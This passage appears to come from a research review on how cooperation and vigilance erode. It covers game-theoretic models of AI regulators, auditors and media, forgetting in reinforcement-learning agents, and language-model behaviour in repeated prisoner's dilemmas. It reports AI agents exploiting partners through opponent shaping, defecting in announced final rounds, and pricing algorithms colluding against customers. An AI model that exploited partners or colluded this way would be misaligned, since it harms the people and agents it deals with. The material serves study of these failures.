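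Reputation also fails if too few people see what happened. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) compared 4,096 strategies, each made up of rules for when to help and rules for judging others. Earlier researchers had already identified the eight stable strategies that earned the most. Followers of these strategies help people with good reputations, refuse those with bad ones, and think badly of anyone who refuses a person in good standing. Occasional mistakes always leave a few people with bad reputations, so those who refuse to help them keep an advantage if others excuse their refusals.

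Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta then added cheats who sometimes refuse to help regardless of the other person's reputation, and let some acts go unseen. Whether cheats could invade depended on a rule resembling Hamilton's rule in biology, which holds that helping a relative can evolve if relatedness multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost. In their version, the chance of discovery replaces relatedness. With a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1, direct substitution implies that others would have to discover about one act of cheating in three to keep cheats out. Many faults in AI systems would be hard to detect that often, because most users cannot recognise them.

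### Paying the media to investigate

Users who cannot judge an AI system themselves might follow someone who can. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users can always adopt a system, never adopt one, follow free media that recommend at random, or pay c_i to follow media that investigate developers. Investigative media judge a developer correctly with probability q, which is 0.9 in the main runs. The model has no regulator, so the only penalty for developers is losing the users who turn them down.

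Paying for investigative media led to the same cycle as direct monitoring because, once most developers were safe, users who adopted everything saved the fee. In finite-population simulations, the users who still followed the media stopped the rise of unsafe developers, and the cycle started again.

The payoffs show where these changes begin. In one set of runs, a safe product gave the user 0.4, an unsafe one cost the user 0.8, and each adoption earned the developer 0.4. Safety cost the developer 0.2 and media cost the user 0.05. With these values, following the media is better than adopting everything only if more than about 12% of developers are unsafe. If the remaining users adopt everything, developers do better by being safe only if more than

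c / ((2q − 1)b_c)

of users follow the media, which is about 63%. This is far above the 11% in *Trust or Check?*, mainly because safety takes half of a developer's revenue here and an eighth there. Less accurate media would need even more followers.

The cycle does not always restart. In a very large population with no mutation, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tested 1,172,286 combinations of starting shares, and 38.6% ended with only unsafe developers and no adoption. The population kept cycling when half of the developers were safe at the start, but collapsed when 45% were. Finite populations with mutation consistently escaped this collapse because some users kept trying the investigative media.

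### Regulators and discerning users

A regulator can fine developers as well as inform users, but it has to be willing to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations. Regulators receive funding of 4 whenever a user adopts an AI system, and effective enforcement costs them 0.5. They receive the funding whether or not they enforce the rules, so they always do better by not enforcing them. Raising the fine for developers makes no difference, because regulators don't collect it.

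Alalawi and colleagues first tried rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. If regulators gain 1.5 per catch after subtracting the cost of imposing the punishment, enforcement is worthwhile only when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Safety costs developers 0.5 and the fine is 1.5, so they do better by being safe only when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. The populations could cycle indefinitely, as in the inspection game.

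The result was better when users could see how well regulators were doing. Discerning users adopted AI only if the regulator had a good reputation, so a regulator that stopped enforcing the rules lost its funding. Enforcement then earned 4 and cost 0.5, even when every developer was safe. This broke the cycle as long as enforcement was cheap. When it cost 5, more than the funding it protected, regulators stopped enforcing the rules.

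However, users in this version could only trust conditionally or never adopt. If some could trust regardless of the regulator's reputation, they would earn the same as discerning users while all regulators enforced the rules, because information about reputation is free in the model. The share of discerning users could then drift, and once it fell below one in eight (0.5/4), regulators surrounded by safe developers would save more by neglecting enforcement than they lost in funding. Publishing regulators' records therefore makes it easier for users to be discerning but doesn't ensure that enough of them are.

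### What makes an auditor reliable

Journalists and other commentators have costs of their own. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added them as a fourth population. A commentator gains b_I for a correct recommendation and loses c_w for a wrong one. Investigating costs c_I and guarantees a correct answer, while a commentator who does not investigate is wrong with probability p_w. If a share y of users follows the recommendations, investigating pays when

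y · p_w · (b_I + c_w) > c_I.

With p_w = 0.5, b_I = 5, c_w = 1, c_I = 0.5 and every user following, the left side is 3, so commentators have a strong reason to investigate. The simulations could produce safe systems without effective regulators if commentators investigated developers, but if they investigated regulators, the regulators still had to enforce the rules. Low rewards for accuracy and low penalties for errors led to less investigation and more unsafe development.

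If p_w is fixed, investigation would stay worthwhile after developers improve, because the condition does not depend directly on how many of them are unsafe. But p_w may not be fixed. A commentator could skip the investigation and call every system safe, which would be wrong only as often as developers are unsafe, so this strategy would become more profitable as safety improved. Compared with that strategy, and with the numbers above, investigating would be worthwhile only if more than about 8% of developers were unsafe.

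Balabanova and colleagues also gave the four roles to copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large, with the payoffs written into the prompt. When the reputational reward was high enough, the commentators investigated. The regulators mostly did not enforce the rules. Each game lasted only one round, so it could not show whether commentators would become careless after a run of safe systems.

The way auditors are paid can make them less dependent on finding cheats. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators and governments pay those regulators. Companies see how thorough their regulator is before they decide whether to develop AI safely. Thorough regulation costs the regulator 1 more per company than cutting corners, but a regulator that cuts corners detects nothing.

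Bova and colleagues compared two ways of paying:

- A "bounty incentive" pays the regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. If thorough regulation deters companies, there is nothing to catch, so a good regulator loses 1 and a careless one loses nothing.
- A "vigilant incentive" always pays the regulator, unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. Successful deterrence then earns the full payment.

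They found that bounties destabilised the market and vigilant incentives supported it. They also warned that generous payments could slow companies down when the risks were low.

Suppose a government using vigilant incentives pays a regulator g per company and discovers a share k of the failures that regulators miss. If companies behave safely only under thorough regulators, a thorough regulator earns g − 1 and a careless one earns (1 − k)g. Being thorough earns the regulator more if kg exceeds 1. The government must therefore pay more than 1 per company if it discovers every missed failure, and more than 10 if it discovers a tenth of them. Private auditors therefore do not remove the need for public monitoring, and Bova and colleagues likewise conclude that governments must keep a strong capacity of their own.

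Drift could also affect this arrangement. While all regulators are thorough, companies that are always safe earn the same as companies that are safe only under thorough regulators, so their shares can change by chance. If a careless regulator oversees always-safe companies, the government finds no failures and the regulator keeps its whole payment. With g = 2 and k = 1, carelessness is more profitable than thoroughness once more than half of companies are always safe, much as ALLC players make defection profitable. As regulators became careless, conditionally safe companies would start taking risks.

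An AI system might instead audit itself. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models competition between an agent that seeks its users' approval and one that checks each request for harm and sometimes changes or refuses it. Users pool their experiences in a record of harm that never shrinks. Even so, they drift back to the approval-seeking agent unless adoption of the self-auditing one reaches a critical level.

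Above that level, the self-auditing agent will very probably take over, and in the model this is irreversible. The takeover benefits the community only if the agent's audit measures what the community considers harmful. If the audit gives little weight to a harm that people care about, the community ends up permanently worse off.

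## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents adjust their behaviour to their own payoffs, so an agent could stop retaliating against cheats without copying anyone. The Q-learning agents in *Trust or Check?* estimated the payoffs of ready-made strategies, but Q-learning agents more often estimate the long-run payoff of each move in each situation. These estimates are called Q-values.

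An agent that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma can be in four situations, depending on who cooperated last time. With two possible moves in each, it has eight Q-values. After every round it updates only one of them, the value of the move it has just made in the situation it was in:

new value = old value + α(payoff + γM − old value)

Here M is the highest Q-value in the situation that follows, γ sets how much future payoffs count, and α is the learning rate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) shows that once both players cooperate and neither experiments, every round follows mutual cooperation, so the agent updates only the value of cooperating in that situation. The values that determine how it would react to a defection no longer change.

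### Stale values and overwritten values

Suppose b = 3, c = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and an agent has the following Q-values when lasting cooperation begins.

| What happened last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 16 | 15 |
| Only the partner defected | 13 | 15 |

This agent picks the move with the higher value, so it cooperates after mutual cooperation and retaliates after a defection. Each round of mutual cooperation earns it 2 points and closes 1% of the gap between the 16 and 20, the true long-run value of cooperating. If the agent stores its values in a table, the 13 and the 15 in the bottom row will be the same after a million such rounds. Those two values may be out of date, because they reflect how earlier partners reacted to retaliation, but the agent will still retaliate after a defection.

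A neural network computes all its values from shared parameters, so learning about one situation can change the values for another. In a minimal example, the value of cooperating is u after mutual cooperation and u − v after the partner alone defects. Training can adjust both numbers, which start at u = 16 and v = 3. Rounds of mutual cooperation raise u towards 20 and do not change v, so the value of cooperating after a defection rises from 13 towards 17, while the value of retaliating stays at 15. After 69 rounds, u passes 18 and u − v passes 15, so the agent would forgive a defection even though it has not seen one in those rounds.

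If the agent is still learning when a defector arrives, it loses four rounds before it retaliates again. If its developer stopped the training before deployment, the defector can exploit it indefinitely. Real networks have far more parameters, and an update could strengthen retaliation as easily as weaken it. But as long as no partner defects, training doesn't correct updates that weaken retaliation.

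Networks can forget dangers they have learned to avoid. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) trained Q-learning networks on simple tasks with avoidable disasters, such as letting a balanced pole fall. As the agents improved, disasters disappeared from their recent experience, and the agents then drifted back into them. This continued as long as they kept learning. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, and suggests the same explanation.

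Values for situations outside the current training data can also change quickly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that networks learning Atari games changed their preferred move in a large fraction of situations within a few updates. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines this "churn" as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for situations outside the latest batch of training data.

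These experiments make it plausible that a network could lose its tendency to retaliate during a long period of cooperation, but they did not test this, because their agents had no partners that could defect. A direct test would be to train a network until it retaliates, pair it for a long time with partners that always cooperate, and then introduce a defector.

### Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

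Bertrand and colleagues studied a Q-learning agent with one round of memory that plays against a copy of itself. The agent can settle on only three strategies: always defect (ALLD); grim trigger, which defects forever after any defection; and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that an agent paired with a TFT player learns ALLC if γ is above c/b, which is one third in the running example, and ALLD if it is below. Retaliating against a TFT player starts a feud, so at γ = 0.9 retaliating is worth about 11 points in the long run, while forgiving is worth 20. Here the agent becomes lenient because it has met defections and learned that forgiving them earns more, which resembles selection for ALLC when players make mistakes.

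Against a partner who plays win-stay, lose-shift, retaliating is worth 18 points and forgiving about 15, because after one player defects, both defect once and then return to cooperation. Geng and colleagues find this strategy stable when γ exceeds c/(b − c), which is one half in the example. The strategy also gives partners a reason not to become ALLC players, since a win-stay, lose-shift player that defects against one by accident earns 3 points instead of 2 and keeps defecting. Without accidents or experiments, this reason disappears because the two strategies always behave the same way.

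In simulations with γ = 0.6, Bertrand and colleagues started agents at always defecting (ALLD), with optimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn. The agents usually learned to cooperate when they explored rarely and learned slowly, but never when they explored 20% of the time. A neural-network version also learned win-stay, lose-shift. It learned to retaliate against a lone defection last, after about 6,000 iterations. Its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%, so occasional defections continued throughout, and the experiment does not show what happens when they stop.

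Learning can also produce cycles in which cooperation doesn't collapse. Geng and colleagues let agents choose among whole strategies based on what each would earn against the current population. The agents moved from ALLD through TFT to GTFT, then cycled among GTFT, ALLC and a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100% during these cycles, even though they included ALLC.

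Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that never copied one another. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected, and it adjusted both in the direction that raised its payoff fastest. The population ended at always defecting (ALLD) when all agents learned at the same rate, but at generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) when learning rates varied widely. Forgiveness collapsed early in both cases, but when rates varied, slow learners were still reciprocating at that point, which allowed cooperation to grow again.

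An agent in this model gains by cooperating more only if its partners' probability of cooperating is at least c/b higher after a cooperative move than after a defection. Forgiveness therefore rises until partners forgive a share of about 1 − c/b of defections. This is the limit from the first section, at which a constant defector earns as much as the cooperators do. Drift, unlike learning, can carry a population past this limit. But the learners stop so close to it that a small further increase in leniency would make constant defection profitable.

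### Learned punishment in pricing games

Two sellers who keep their prices high face a similar dilemma, because each could gain customers by undercutting the other. Their cooperation harms customers, but researchers can use it to test whether learning agents retain a response to defection. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that pairs of Q-learning sellers settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted this as learned punishment.

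*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, so its table covered 225 situations. Exploration declined towards zero during training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched learning off to examine what the sellers had learned.

They confirmed the original pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. But further tests suggested that the sellers had not learned to deter cheating:

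- A forced price increase triggered the same reaction as a price cut.
- When the researchers paired sellers with an opponent programmed to punish any price cut permanently, 77% undercut it within four periods.
- A seller who planned the best possible deviation against its own partner, instead of a single price cut, would have raised its profits by 17.5% on average.
- When sellers from different pairs met, most of the coordination disappeared. On a scale from 0 for competitive prices to 1 for monopoly prices, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

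This happened because each pair of sellers kept visiting the same few situations as exploration declined. The values for other situations stayed at their starting levels or reflected only a handful of trials. The sellers therefore never had enough experience to learn to punish properly. They had not forgotten how, because a table keeps its values for situations that the sellers stop visiting. Prices stayed high because neither seller tried the profitable deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also built punishment rules by hand in the same kind of table, which shows that the format could have stored them.

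*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), by contrast, reports punishment in every run that the analysis retained, but the analysis excluded runs in which the tested price cut was profitable. This is compatible with the results of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who also found that a simple price cut is rarely profitable. They disagree with the usual interpretation because a cleverer deviation is profitable.

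*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can learn grim trigger under certain conditions. Whether high prices lock in depends only on the Q-values at the collusive price, while the threat to punish also depends on Q-values elsewhere. High prices can therefore persist whether or not the sellers would respond to cheating.

### Forgetting in self-play

Game-playing systems often train by self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past versions of itself. If those opponents drop a tactic, the agent may lose its defence against it. *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games* (2020) defines forgetting in multi-agent settings as failing to respond properly to behaviour that other agents have shown before.

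*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors. Under the simplest form of self-play, in which the agent always plays against its latest version, successive versions alternated between beating and losing to one another. Once an agent has learned to beat rock, training doesn't reward it for remembering how to beat scissors until its opponent plays scissors again.

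OpenAI planned for this when it trained OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the risk of "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against many kinds of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its most recent past version.

These games have a winner and a loser, so the agents have no reason to cooperate. The results are evidence that agents can lose learned responses when their opponents' play no longer requires them, but not that cooperation makes agents lenient.

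### Agents that exploit how others learn

An exploitative agent can also take advantage of a partner who sees every defection. An ordinary learning agent treats its partner as a fixed part of its environment and shifts towards whichever actions currently earn the most reward. An agent that accounts for this can choose its moves to steer what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

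Opponent shaping began as a way to get agents to cooperate. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect its partner's next learning update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting, while LOLA agents unexpectedly arrived at tit-for-tat. M-FOS, introduced in 2022, shapes a partner's learning without explicitly modelling the partner.

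An agent that shapes its opponent's learning can end up exploiting an ordinary learner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a system to find its own learning rule by maximising an agent's earnings over a long series of matches. The resulting agent played 50 matches of 20 rounds against an ordinary learner. Both began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the shaping agent in only 16.4%.

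Lee and colleagues reran the matches with the shaping agent using only its final strategy from the start. The ordinary learner then cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on how the shaping agent changed its behaviour over time. When the shaping agent played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, so a developer who tested it only against copies would have seen an almost perfectly cooperative agent.

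Small language models can also learn to exploit a partner's cooperation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each per round. When one agent learned to shape the other's behavior, it earned 3.96 points per round and its partner earned 0.10. The shaping agent first reduced its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it again.

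Partners that cooperated more at the start were easier to exploit. Shaping agents stopped cooperating with them sooner, although the partners' final earnings were close to zero in every case. The models could only choose between two labels and could not talk to each other, so the result may not carry over to larger models that negotiate in words. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) likewise describes an agent that models other pricing algorithms and learns to exploit them.

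The agents in these experiments were exploited despite having enough information. The ordinary learner in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment received both players' last moves before each choice. Monitoring protects an agent only if the agent responds in a way that makes cheating unprofitable, and an agent that adjusts to every short-term incentive can learn to accept being cheated.

### How closely this resembles drift

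Evolutionary drift and forgetting in a neural network have the same cause. While every partner cooperates, an agent that would retaliate against defection earns the same as one that would not, so neither imitation nor training preserves the tendency to retaliate.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Drift needs a population whose members copy one another, and it slows as the population grows. A single network can lose a response without copying others, at a speed that depends on its learning rate and structure. Its changes are side effects of what it is learning about other situations, so they are not random. An agent that uses a table does not change without new experience.

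Recovery also differs, because a population of defectors recovers only once enough TFT players appear, while an agent that is still learning may start retaliating after a few losses. However, if a developer deploys thousands of copies of one fixed model, all of them have the same weakness, and there is no vigilant minority from which retaliation could spread. This follows from how developers distribute models, but the simulations described here did not test it.

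### Exploration, varied partners and replay

Continued exploration keeps producing situations that call for retaliation, much as mutation does in evolving populations. But agents learn slowly if they rarely explore. If two cooperating agents each depart from their preferred move 1% of the time, each faces a lone defection by its partner about once in 100 rounds. Because it normally retaliates, it tries forgiving such a defection only about once in 10,000 rounds. An agent cannot produce these situations through its own exploration, because the unprovoked defection has to come from its partner. Too much exploration destroys cooperation, as a rate of 20% did in Bertrand and colleagues' simulations.

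Developers can instead supply defections by varying the training partners. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against past versions of itself. According to *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), the training league for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, included both past versions and "exploiters", agents that trained only to find and attack the main agent's weaknesses. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trained against strong opponents, its own past versions and deliberately flawed players.

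Over six rounds, Lee and colleagues trained new opponents, called exploiters, to beat their agent and added them to its training pool. In matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, this reduced a measure of the agent's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. The test does not show whether training against exploiters would also preserve retaliation in a game where both players can gain from cooperating.

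*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half of their 100-round games against other learners and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They had to infer from the moves what kind of partner they faced, and they learned to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection, as did agents told whom they were playing.

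Weis and colleagues trained a new agent against one that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies, and the new agent learned to extort it. Two extortionate agents then pushed each other towards cooperation. Training with a varied pool of partners can therefore teach an agent to recognise cheats but still leave it open to a partner that exploits its willingness to adapt, unless the pool also includes such partners.

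Replaying old experience is useful when suitable partners are no longer available. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) introduced a method that mixes new and stored experience, and found that it almost eliminated forgetting. But ordinary storage may not be enough for rare events, because new, uneventful experience crowds them out. Lipton and colleagues therefore kept dangerous situations in a separate store and trained a second network to recognise them, drawing half of its examples from that store. On their simple tasks, the agents then avoided disaster indefinitely. A store of past defections could work similarly, but it would contain only the kinds of cheating the agent had already met.

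Replay may also look useless to a developer who judges it by average performance. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, restarting the agent from situations that had led to crashes made it more cautious but did not improve its average reward. Similarly, an agent that retaliates earns nothing extra while its partners are honest, so a developer has to test it with partners that cheat to see the benefit.

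Designers can also build in the response so that training cannot remove it. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), one version of the agents kept a constant, high readiness to punish. Their partners learned to avoid punishment by defecting less, so punishment became rare. Against opponents that followed fixed rules and so could not learn, the same agents kept punishing to no effect.

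## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model starts its first game with habits it acquired in training, and its weights do not change during play in the experiments described here. If it trusts a partner too readily, the cause is probably its training rather than a loss of vigilance. Drift requires agents to copy prompts or strategies from one another over many generations. Few experiments allow this, so most of the evidence is about how conditional a model's trust is after training.

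### How recent models respond to defection

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on a set of games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In most games the models played ten rounds, knew that number in advance and saw every earlier move. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, depending on their partner's previous move.

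| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The Claude models play much like tit-for-tat (TFT), and GPT-5 Nano plays much like a player who always defects (ALLD). None of the models in the table resembles a player who always cooperates (ALLC). In a long game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constant defector earns 1 + 4x points per round against a player who forgives a share x of defections. This exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation only if the other player forgives more than half of defections, and Claude Opus 4.6 forgave fewer than one in twenty.

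Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. These rates are harder to interpret because they depend on whom each model played. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per game and opponent, while the other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played one another.

Cooperation also changed sharply between releases. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A company that upgrades its agents could therefore change how all of them treat their partners at once. Such a change comes from the developer's training choices and can happen whether or not the new behavior earns the agents more. Later releases may also play differently from the ones in the table.

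Affonso's games test only one part of vigilance, how a model responds to its partner's moves. They don't test monitoring, because the prompt lists those moves. A model that reliably retaliates when the prompt lists a defection might still not spend time or money finding out whether one had occurred.

A high cooperation rate alone doesn't show whether an agent's cooperation is conditional. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, found that versions of Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated almost constantly, well above human rates. If their partners rarely defected, tit-for-tat (TFT) and always-cooperate (ALLC) players would have produced nearly the same record.

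### Older models were often more forgiving

Early experiments gave language models a reputation for being nice. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did well in repeated games, particularly those that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, paired three models with opponents that defected at random at various rates. The games lasted 100 rounds, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated.

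In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments, mostly alongside ten classic strategies. After each of the first four phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. In one tournament, three models from rival companies played against one another, a random player, and an algorithm that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. After each round, the match had a 10% chance of ending.

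After cooperating with a partner that defected, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.1%. After both players had defected, the rates were 39.7%, 16.3% and 15.1%. If the models kept to these rates in a long match, a partner that always defected would earn about 3.1 points per round against Claude 3 Haiku, 1.9 against GPT-4o mini and 1.6 against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always defecting against Claude 3 Haiku would therefore earn about as much as mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points per round.

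No constant defector took part in that tournament, and Claude's share of the population grew slightly. Its leniency therefore did it little harm, as the models of drift would predict. The estimate for a constant defector may also be too high, because a model could become less forgiving after repeated defections.

In another tournament, GPT-4o mini did badly because it cooperated at all in very short games, not because its trust was unconditional. Matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round and lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most ended before any player could retaliate. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had disappeared by the third of five phases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time and ended with 16 of the 24 places. The conditional cooperators TFT and GTFT had also disappeared by the third phase. In the few matches that continued after a partner's defection,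 GPT-4o mini retaliated about five times in six.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also kept reintroducing a random player in one tournament. GPT-4o mini forgave 23.4% of defections in it, up from 15.5% in the tournament without reintroduction, and Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave 11.0%, up from 3.4%. They interpret this as adaptation to a noisier environment, but the models received only the history of the current match, which could not show that random players kept returning. The different mix of partners is a simpler explanation, and chance may have contributed because each tournament ran only once.

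### Betrayal after a good record

In Affonso's experiment, Gemini 3 Pro behaved rather like a trust-based defector (TUD). It cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but it never cooperated in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3.1 Pro also always defected in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round, compared with the 10% to 20% Affonso gives as typical for people.

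Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Either way, its partners benefit more than it does, because a partner that defects in the last round gets 5 points instead of 3 if Claude cooperates. The frontier models never played each other, so the experiment does not show how often Gemini would have exploited Claude.

Unlike TUD, the Gemini models waited to stop cooperating until the round that the prompt had identified as the last. Without an announced ending, they might have kept cooperating. A business partner that knew its contract would not be renewed would be in the same position as these models.

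*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the partner switched from one classical strategy to another midway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The language models recognised the switch but adapted more slowly than people did. The same models had matched or outperformed the best of 240 classical strategies in a tournament. A model can therefore do well on average against consistent partners and still respond slowly to one that changes.

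Distrust can persist as well. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites Akata, Fontana and others for the finding that both language models and people find it hard to restore trust after a betrayal. A model that responds late may then keep punishing a partner that has started cooperating again.

### Goals, wording and famous games

Telling a model what to aim for can greatly change how it plays. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues instructed six models to maximise their own points. In single-round games, all the recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in a three-player game, where it mostly did not contribute. The instruction may partly explain why the recent models behaved differently from the Claude models that cooperated in Affonso's final rounds,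 although those Claude models had also just played nine rounds with the same partner.

*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to cooperate more when prompted in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese.

Models' training data also contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including TFT's success. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in this game and suspected that its simplicity or its prominence in training data explained the result. Affonso used neutral labels for the moves, such as J and F, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random match lengths and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful. These conditions may prevent a model from copying a whole solution from the literature, but it could still have learned there that retaliation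 is a good idea.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested the effect of disguising the prisoner's dilemma. Four models wrote strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude and turned them into code. Some prompts described the game openly, while others described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then translated its strategy back into the game.

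The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds in populations of 12 agents, four with each attitude. Attitudes spread according to their success until one had taken over. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs.

| Model | Game described openly | Game disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% |
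| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% |

Aggressive strategies did better for every model when the game was disguised, though the size of the effect varied. Some of the difference may come from translating the strategies rather than from the models' familiarity with the game. Still, it suggests that tests with the textbook game could overstate how well models protect themselves in a real negotiation. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies also helped the aggressive ones, which then won 23% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

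### Selection among strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar's populations come close to neutral drift. With the open description, the cooperative and neutral attitudes each won 49% of the runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two attitudes' strategies earned almost exactly the same against each other, so once the aggressive agents were gone, chance would have decided which attitude took over. When GPT-5.4 Mini revised its own strategies, however, the cooperative attitude won 70% of the time and the neutral one 26%.

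Both attitudes were about equally guarded, so this drift did not lead towards unconditional trust. Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated with aggressive ones in 29.8% of rounds, and its neutral strategies did so in 28.7%. Cheats also could not return, because no new strategies entered and each run stopped once one attitude had taken over.

Tewolde and colleagues studied selection between whole models. In their repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and the models saw the last three rounds. A population with equal numbers of all six models achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the more successful models spread under the replicator equation, the share rose to 99%.

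Selection can thus favour models that cooperate under the right conditions. But the replicator equation leaves out chance, and the experiment introduced no new variants, so a population that reached 99% cooperation could not then drift towards a more lenient version of its most successful model.

Larger groups can do much worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who copied one another's choice of model and attitude, either selfish or collective. The agents' strategies came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the larger groups, selfish agents came to dominate and the combined payoff was low.

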